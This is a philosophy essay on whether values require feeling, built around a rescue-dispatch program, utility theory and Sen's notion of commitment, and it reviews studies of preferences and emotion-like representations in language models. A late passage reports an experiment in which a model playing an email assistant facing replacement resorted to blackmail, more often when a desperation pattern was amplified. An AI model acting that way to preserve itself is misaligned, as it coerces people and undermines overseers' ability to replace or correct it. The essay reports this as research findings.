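Most of the patients with brain injuries also grew up with ordinary emotions. Elliot was a successful man with a family before his tumour, and the moral knowledge he showed in the laboratory dates from that time. He may have needed guilt and sympathy to acquire it, even if he no longer needs them to use it. People with very early injuries offer a partial test of this idea. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that ventromedial damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists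 repeated attempts to correct it. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults with frontal damage from before they were 16 months old. Both lied, stole and neglected their own children. Unlike Elliot, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas at the level of young children, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

These two cases suggest that human beings need this part of the brain, and perhaps the emotions that depend on it, to learn morality. But two cases are very few, and the injuries may have affected other kinds of learning, such as learning from punishment or adjusting to changes in what is rewarded. Even if human children do need early emotion to learn morality, that could be because of how human brains learn. Evolution produced a brain that uses emotion to direct attention, store the results of past choices and start action. When an injury removes the emotion, nothing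 else is ready to take over those tasks. Maren's mind would need some other way of doing what emotion does in us, and we can't learn from experiments on damaged human brains whether such a mind is possible.

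## What a weighted list of preferences has and lacks

Maren's mind would have to do nearly everything an ordinary mind does, but without feeling. A system with only a weighted list of preferences is at the other extreme. Its list is a set of outcomes or features with numbers attached that determine which option it chooses. Many people would immediately say that such a system has no values, and they may well be right. But a bare list lacks many things besides feeling, so the lack of feeling may not be the reason.

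### A program that dispatches rescue crews

Suppose a river floods and traps five people on a roof. The local rescue service has a program that decides what to send. It gives each option 100 points for every person the crew would probably save, then subtracts 1 point for every $1,000 spent and 1 for every minute the crew needs to get there.

| Option | People saved | Cost | Minutes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
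| Helicopter | 4 | $90,000 | 20 | 400 − 90 − 20 = 290 |
| Boats | 3 | $5,000 | 40 | 300 − 5 − 40 = 255 |
| Trucks | 2 | $2,000 | 60 | 200 − 2 − 60 = 138 |

The program sends the helicopter. If the flight cost $130,000, the helicopter's score would fall to 250 and the program would send the boats, even though one more person would drown. The weights imply a price of $100,000 per life, whether or not the programmers thought of them that way.

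The program estimates lives, costs and times from maps and price lists, adds up the points and sends whatever scores highest. It doesn't learn from past rescues, can't assess its weights and doesn't carry plans over from one flood to the next.

### What the numbers measure

Economists call numbers of this kind utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where "value" means value according to the agent. The rule assumes an agent to whom things have value, but something whose choices fit the rule isn't necessarily such an agent.

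In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when a chooser's preferences between gambles can be represented by utilities. In outline, there are four conditions:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* A chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. *Continuity.* If the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that the chooser ranks level with B.
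4. *Independence.* A chooser who prefers A to B still prefers A when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

If preferences meet these conditions, we can give each outcome x a number u(x) so that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. The function u is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

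The dispatch program has such a function if it also uses its scores to deal with risk. Suppose a storm may force the helicopter back and leave only the trucks. If the helicopter gets through with probability p, the expected score for trying it is 290p + 138(1 − p). The boats score 255 for certain, and the two are equal when p is about 0.77. The program therefore sends the helicopter if its chance is better than that, and otherwise the boats. Other sets of numbers would lead to exactly the same choices:

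| Option | Original score | Multiplied by 1,000 | Minus 500 | Rescaled from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helicopter | 290 | 290,000 | −210 | 1 |
| Boats | 255 | 255,000 | −245 | 0.77 |
| Trucks | 138 | 138,000 | −362 | 0 |

A new function v represents the same preferences between gambles as u if and only if v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a is positive. Squaring the original scores would keep the three options in the same order but lower the break-even chance to about 0.71, so the squared scores represent different preferences between gambles.

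The scale is therefore arbitrary. If the next county's program multiplies every weight by 1,000, so that a life is worth 100,000 points, it still sends the same crews and doesn't care a thousand times as much about people on roofs.

The zero point is arbitrary too. If a program scores 100 points for each person saved and five people are in danger, subtracting 500 points from every option gives the same scores as deducting 100 points for each death. We might describe the first program as pursuing rescues and the second as avoiding deaths, but they would always make the same choices. A human dispatcher can look forward to a rescue or dread a death, and these states have opposite valence. We can't tell from a utility function which state a chooser is in, or whether it is in either.

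The numbers do fix the ratios between differences. The step from trucks to boats is worth a little over three times the step from boats to helicopter, however we rescale. Economists disagree about whether these ratios mean anything outside choices between gambles. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, cites Leonard Savage, who warned against confusing this kind of utility with the older notion of utility without risk, and Kenneth Arrow, who called measurable utility under certainty meaningless. On the other side, Peter Wakker observed that game theorists already use the same numbers as a unit of exchange between players, and thought this was no more or less disputable than using them for choices without risk.

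Even if the ratios show how important one thing is compared with another, they don't show how much anything matters overall. Suppose Ines and a bored neighbour would make the same choices about the forest, including all the gambles. We could give them the same utility function, although she lies awake when the wind gets up and he would hardly notice if the whole ranking changed tomorrow. The function omits this difference, only part of which is a difference in feeling. Ines also thinks about the forest more often, has built more of her life around it and would be harder to talk out of her priorities. A system could in principle have all of these traits without feeling anything.

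### Sen on commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argues that one ranking can't describe a person's motives. He criticises a definition of preference that economists often use. If you choose x when you could have had y, you have "revealed" a preference for x, and your utility is just a number that is higher for x than for y. By this definition, anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant, and so does the dispatch program.

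Sen points out that this way of explaining behaviour is close to circular, because it explains what people do by their preferences and defines their preferences by what they do. It still has some content, since people's choices can be inconsistent. But it leaves out other evidence about what people want and ignores that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations. Sen mocks the idea that we can understand an attitude only through choices by recalling a question from his English literature exam in Calcutta, which asked candidates to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say whom they would choose.

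Sen then distinguishes two kinds of concern for others. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, he calls your concern sympathy. Your own welfare then depends on what happens to someone else, so acting on that concern may still be best for you. If it doesn't make you personally worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls your concern commitment, and acting on it may mean knowingly choosing an option that leaves you worse off.

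Suppose Ines can sell her land, keep it, or keep it and spend two years campaigning against the road. For her own comfort, she ranks selling first and campaigning last, but she reverses that order when she considers what she thinks she owes the forest. She keeps the land and doesn't campaign. A list of her choices would put that option first, but it wouldn't show that she had compromised between two opposite rankings. Sen thinks that someone with no use for such distinctions would be "a bit of a fool", even if all his choices were consistent.

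John Harsanyi had already separated a person's moral preferences from her personal ones. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains Sen's objection that two rankings don't determine what she should do when they conflict. Sen proposes ranking the rankings themselves. Ines might rank highest an ordering that puts the forest first, then the ordering she acts on, then the one that considers only her comfort. *Rational Fools* (1977) calls this a metaranking. With it, we can say that she wishes she were more willing to campaign, which no single ranking of her three options can express.

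The dispatch program ranks options by lives, cost and speed, and combines these rankings using weights that fix how much each consideration counts. But it doesn't rank different sets of weights, so nothing in it corresponds to thinking that it ought to put less weight on money.

Commitment is concern that doesn't require feeling bad about what happens to others, so it is a surprising thing to use against an entity that feels nothing. Maren can't have sympathy in Sen's sense if sympathy means being upset, but she would stop a wrong that doesn't upset her. If Sen is right that a simple ranking leaves out commitment, it leaves out something Maren has. Programmers could also add a metaranking to the dispatch program by storing several sets of weights with an order among them. But that would be only a second list, and Watson's question about higher-order desires applies to it too. Someone would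 have to explain why the program's ranking of weights is any more its own than the weights are.

### One scale for everything

Anderson's view that we value things in several ways, such as loving, respecting and using them, supports another objection. The dispatch program treats the people on the roof and the money in the budget alike, as sources of points. A human dispatcher with the same budget might also refuse to send the helicopter, but she could think the people were owed an apology, and she wouldn't think the $125,000 she saved had made up for the fourth person. She values the person and the money in different ways, even when she has to choose between them.

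The same is true of the pilot. Suppose the flight would probably save four people but would very likely kill him. The program would count his death as 100 points lost. The dispatcher may think that his life, unlike the fuel, isn't hers to use, so she can ask him to go but can't order him to.

This shows that respect isn't the same as giving something a high weight. If the dispatcher only gave the pilot's life a high weight, she would order him to go as soon as there were enough people on the roof. But the case doesn't show that respect has to be felt. Someone can ask for consent and accept a refusal as final without emotion, although Anderson thinks respect normally involves emotion too.

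### Wanting without valuing

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker separate wanting from valuing in a different way in their chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (edited by Lauria and Deonna, 2017). They reject the view that you must evaluate something as good to desire it, whether by believing it is good or by its seeming good to you.

In one of their examples, a man in a long business meeting remembers a joke. It would offend several of his colleagues, it is out of place and it isn't even funny. He sees nothing good about telling it, but he still wants to. In another, Pauline loves old art house films, but several recent French ones have disappointed her. A new one has divided the critics, and she badly wants to see it. She will think her evening wasted if it is bad, and she has no idea whether it will be, so she suspends judgement about whether seeing it would be good. Someone can also believe that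 a thing is good without wanting it. Pollyanna, a hopeless optimist, has to go to prison for a theft she didn't commit. She manages to believe that this is good because she will have time to read, but she still doesn't want to go.

A defender of the view Döring and Eker attack could say that Pauline sees something good in satisfying her curiosity, and that the man imagines some small thrill in shocking his colleagues. Döring and Eker stipulate that neither is true, and people do seem to have wants like that. They also mention a more ordinary case, in which Thomas wants to go to the kitchen to make coffee but has never formed an opinion about whether going there is good.

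If Döring and Eker are right, then even if the dispatch program had desires, this wouldn't show that it valued what it desired. It could really want people off the roof without judging their rescue good. "Valuing" here means making a positive evaluation, which is less than Ines's lasting attitude towards her forest, so the program would be even further from valuing in her sense.

The program may not have desires at all. According to Döring and Eker, a desire disposes its owner to do whatever they believe will get them the thing desired, but this disposition alone doesn't make a state a desire. They reconsider Quinn's man who turns on radios. If he rushes from one radio to the next, and this keeps disrupting his plans and feels alien to him, he has a compulsive urge. We plan around an urge, as a man with a tic might avoid the front row at a concert. A desire disposes us to form intentions,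 fit them into longer plans and adopt general policies. If the man's state does these things, he is pursuing a real goal, though a strange one. The dispatch program makes no plans and adopts no policies, so on this account its weights aren't desires.

Nothing on their list has to be felt. They accept that some desires are conscious episodes, such as the sudden longing to see your nieces when you pass two children in the street, but they don't think a lasting desire has to include a disposition to have them. To have desires in their sense, the dispatch program would need a way to make and keep plans.

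### Whether a richer ranking could be enough

Someone who thinks that preferences are enough for values can reply that these objections apply only to crude lists. If the dispatcher may not order the pilot to his death, we can rank "four saved after the pilot was forced" far below "four saved after the pilot volunteered". If Ines regrets not campaigning, we can include her regret in the description of the outcome.

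Sen himself later described a choice that seems to need this treatment. At dinner, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, although he would take one if there were two. Adding a second apple reverses his preference if we describe his options as "an apple" and "no apple", but he is consistent if we describe one option as "taking the last apple".

We can also rank options without putting them all on one scale. Suppose the rescue service tells the program never to let anyone die to save money. The program could compare options by lives saved and use cost only to break ties. This ordering is complete and transitive, but it violates continuity. If the boats and the trucks would save the same number of people and the trucks were cheaper, any chance that the boats would save one more person, however small, would outweigh the difference in price. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function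 can represent these preferences, so a ranking can have more structure than a weighted sum can represent.

If we described the options in enough detail and allowed flexible enough orderings, we could probably write down a ranking that matches everything Ines would choose. But if we can always redescribe the options, any sequence of choices fits some ranking, even choices made by rolling dice. Any system that makes choices would then have preferences in this sense, so we couldn't use them to decide whether it has values.

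A ranking that records a pattern of choices also differs from whatever produces the pattern. A printout of Ines's whole ranking, left in a drawer, would rank everything as she does but wouldn't value anything. A program that looked up her answers on the list would at least act on them, but it would have no answer for a new kind of road that wasn't listed, whereas she would ask what the road would do to the forest. She produces the ranking from a fairly small set of concerns, beliefs and plans, and can extend it. Defenders of preferences can rightly answer that a system could produce the ranking in the same way, but that system would have more than a list.

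### What the main accounts would add

The accounts of desire and valuing differ on whether the dispatch program lacks only an extra component or would have to feel.

| Account | What the bare list lacks | Whether a system without feeling could add it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference as consistent choice | Nothing | It already has it |
| Michael Smith on desire | Perhaps beliefs about what its actions will achieve | Yes, if unconscious states can be beliefs |
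| Döring and Eker on desire | Intentions, plans and policies | Yes, on the same condition |
| Schroeder on desire | Learning from reward | Yes |
| Smithies on desire | Pleasure in imagining the outcome | No |
| Lewis on valuing | A desire to have its desires | Yes, if desire needn't involve feeling |
| Frankfurt on caring | Readiness to keep a fading desire alive | Yes, on the same condition |
| Bratman on valuing | A policy of treating its aim as a reason | Yes, on the same condition |
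| Michael Smith on valuing | A belief that there is good reason to save lives | Disputed, since it may take consciousness to have such a belief |
| Surface-account in Jahn and Beck | Emotional dispositions and most deliberative ones | In part, and nobody has fixed how much is enough |
| Layer-account in Jahn and Beck | A state that represents lives as valuable | Disputed, for the same reason as a belief |
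| Scheffler on valuing | A value judgement, emotions and a sense that they are merited | Only if emotions can be unfelt |
| Rossi and Tappolet on valuing | A sentiment | Only if emotions can be unfelt |
| Helm on valuing | A pattern of felt emotions | No |

The entry for the layer-account needs some explanation, because the program does contain the number 100 and uses it whenever lives are at stake. The same number could stand for a legal penalty or a price, and the program would work the same way, so the number alone doesn't seem to represent lives as *valuable*. For that, the system would presumably have to treat the number as possibly mistaken, for instance by reconsidering it when someone shows that it leads to absurd results, which the dispatch program can't do.

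On almost every account, including those that never mention feeling, a bare weighted list is not enough for valuing. The program as it stands qualifies only on the row about preference. This strongly supports the claim that a system with only a weighted list has no values.

### Why this doesn't show that feeling is necessary

It is easy to slide from that claim to a much more general one:

- *Bare list*: a system that has only a weighted list of preferences has no values.
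- *Feeling needed*: an entity that feels nothing has no values.

Even if a weighted list of preferences isn't enough for valuing, it doesn't follow that an entity that feels nothing can't value anything. Similarly, a dictionary has no ears and can't translate a poem, but that doesn't mean nothing without ears could translate one. The inference also requires that an entity without feeling can never have more than a weighted list. The table shows why this is false. A system without feeling can have versions of plans, learning and policies, which are more than a list, even if it remains disputed whether they amount to desires or beliefs.

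We can see this by improving the dispatch program one step at a time. First, programmers give it a detailed model of the district so that it can handle rescues nobody foresaw. Next, they let it change its methods when they fail and maintain plans over several years. Then they let it test its own weights against cases and arguments, and change them. By this stage, it might tell the rescue service that $100,000 is an indefensible price for a life, and refuse to go back to the old weights without a better argument, though it still feels nothing. A critic who denies that it has values can no longer argue that it has only a list, and needs a separate reason, such as the constitution route's premise that valuing includes emotion.

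Adding just any feeling to the original program wouldn't help either. Suppose it had a pleasant experience whenever the screen turned blue, but chose exactly as before. No one would say it now valued the people on the roof. We might be more tempted to say so if it felt a pang of distress whenever it expected someone to drown, because that feeling would be *about the people* and would presumably affect what the program does. So the bare list lacks either a feeling with the right object and role, or something unfelt with that same object and role.

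Chalmers has an argument about moral status that we can adapt to valuing. He asks us to consider people whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint, and argues that it would be strange if they mattered as much as anyone else while people with no pleasures or pains didn't matter at all. Similarly, suppose an astronomer feels only the faintest satisfaction in her work but pursues it as steadily as Maren does. If she values astronomy, it seems odd that she would stop valuing it if she lost that last trace of satisfaction and nothing else about her changed.

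This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Extremely poor eyesight is only slightly better than none, yet a person who has it can see. If valuing is like seeing, a tiny amount of the right experience could be enough to separate an entity that values things from one that doesn't. The argument better supports the claim that the *amount* of feeling doesn't determine whether an attitude counts as valuing. It also doesn't show that the dispatch program values anything, because it depends on keeping everything else about the astronomer the same, and the program has hardly any of those other features.

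In *Agential value*, Delon goes further than Chalmers. He argues that things can go well or badly for an agent that isn't sentient, because some events are good for it by promoting its aims or letting it plan, decide and explore. His conclusion is about welfare and moral status, and the forest example showed that a thing can matter without valuing anything. But his argument bears on the complaint that nothing can be at stake for an entity without feeling. If he is right, the failure of a long-standing project could be bad for the improved dispatch program. Whether the program also valued the project would still depend on which account in the table is true.

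### Whether language models have stable preferences

People who say that a system with only a weighted list has no values often have current AI systems in mind. They are assuming that these systems contain nothing more than such a list, and researchers have begun to investigate whether that is true of language models. A language model is a neural network that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They usually then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Nobody writes a list of weighted preferences into it, so the first question is whether it has one.

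Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and asked models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and used this formula for the probability that a model chooses x over y:

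P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 and each utility has a variance of 1/2, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted the preferences of larger, more capable models better than those of small ones. The larger models' preferences were also more decisive and less likely to be circular, and their ratings of gambles came closer to the expected utility of the outcomes. The researchers calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. That comparison doesn't depend on an arbitrary scale or zero point, because it is between numbers of lives that have equal utility under the fitted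 function.

The experiment measured how consistently models choose between written descriptions. Each utility function is the researchers' summary of a model's answers, not a list found inside the model. An economist could summarise Ines's choices in the same way without supposing that she carries numbers in her head. The researchers could also partly predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, which is some evidence that the models represent these outcomes as better or worse, but not that anything feels better or worse to them.

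Other researchers doubt that the preferences are stable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested surveys meant to measure the cultural values of language models. They found that models' answers often changed with the format of the questions, that a model's answers on some topics did not reliably predict its answers on others, and that instructions to answer from a particular culture's point of view had erratic effects. They also re-examined the comparison of lives in different countries. When GPT-4o could treat the lives as equal, it usually did, so the ranking seems to be due in large part to the original questions forcing a choice.

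This doesn't show that GPT-4o has no such preference. Its later training may have taught it to give the uncontroversial answer whenever it can, while leaving a slight tendency that only a forced choice reveals. But a preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose is unlikely to be something it values. If a person ranked her friends only when a stranger made her, we would also doubt that the ranking reflected what she values.

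In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) compared language models' stated preferences with their behavior. They asked models which topics they preferred, then let them move around a virtual environment where different places offered different topics, sometimes with costs or rewards attached. The stated preferences often matched the behavior, though much more closely in some models than in others. But when they gave the models a questionnaire about things like autonomy and purpose in life, the answers changed with small changes in wording that kept the same meaning. Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether their methods measure welfare at all.

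Unstable preferences count against valuing, since valuing is a lasting attitude. But they aren't decisive, because people's preferences are unstable too. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safe programme was described as one that would "save" 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When it was described as one in which 400 people would "die", only 22 per cent did. By this test the dispatch program is more consistent than most people, since its choices would be the same whether we counted lives saved or lives lost. We still think people have values because we have other evidence, such as how they live over many years, and a conversation with a language model usually provides no comparable evidence.

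So a language model may have less than a weighted list, if its choices are too unstable for any list to describe. But it also has abilities that a list lacks, which resemble the improvements to the dispatch program. It can describe a flooded district, explain why a rescue matters and change its answer when someone points out a mistake in its argument. Whether these abilities amount to belief and deliberation is disputed, but a critic can't dismiss the model's values just by saying that it has only weighted preferences.

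### Emotion-like representations in language models

Researchers have also looked inside language models for something like emotion. They usually record a model's internal activity while it processes text about one emotion, such as fear, and find a pattern that distinguishes this text from text about other emotions. They can then strengthen or weaken the pattern, which they call steering, and see whether the model's output changes. If it does, the pattern affects the output rather than merely accompanying it.

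Ala Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used this approach to study how models work out what emotion a person in a text is feeling. Drawing on appraisal theory, they found patterns for appraisals of an event, such as whether it is pleasant or another person's fault. When they altered these patterns, the emotion the model attributed to the person generally changed as the theory predicts. The experiment measured how models *recognise* emotion, which the affectless person can also do when she infers from J.'s face that he is hurt.

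In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how models *express* emotion. They had models write about the same situations in the tone of different emotions, and found directions in the models' internal activity that matched each emotion across situations. They then identified individual components that produced the emotional tone. By adjusting these components, they could make a model write in a chosen emotion almost every time. Despite the paper's title, this result is about how models write. A novelist can write an angry paragraph without being angry, so a model's ability to do this reliably isn't evidence of anger.

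A study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more relevant because it connects such patterns with choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions and extracted a pattern of activity for each emotion. The patterns also appeared in new situations. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, for instance, the fear pattern grew stronger and the calm pattern weaker as the dose became more dangerous.

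The researchers then asked the model to choose between activities, some appealing and some repugnant. It tended to choose activities that activated the patterns for positive emotions, and strengthening such a pattern while it read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. In another test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that it had information it could use to blackmail the person responsible. The model resorted to blackmail more often when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, and less often when they strengthened the pattern for calm.

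These results bear on "only" because this model's preferences don't seem to be a free-standing list. Representations of emotion influence them, which is part of what functional theories of emotion require. The researchers speak of "functional emotions" and say that their findings don't show that the model feels anything. They measured patterns of activity and the effects of changing them. Álvarez-González and Roige's distinction between two notions of affect implies that evidence about what a state does can't by itself settle whether it feels like anything, or what it feels like.

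The patterns may also lack much of an emotion's functional role. The same pattern becomes active whether the fear belongs to a character in a story, the user or the assistant the model is playing. The patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current text, and don't track one individual's mood over time. Ines's fear for her forest, by contrast, belongs to her and lasts as long as she thinks the fire may spread.

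A defender of the model's values could reply that a sentiment needn't be active all the time, as Ines's isn't while she sleeps. Training also gives the model tendencies that carry over from one conversation to the next, and one of these might be to respond with something like fear whenever a forest is in danger. But the same model can play a property developer who hates trees, and the fear-like pattern may then respond to threats to the development. An actor who plays the developer can still care about the forest when she leaves the stage. To find out whether a language model has anything comparable, researchers would have to test whether its concern for the forest still affects its behavior in roles that give it no reason to show any. Even a clear result would leave open whether the model felt that concern.
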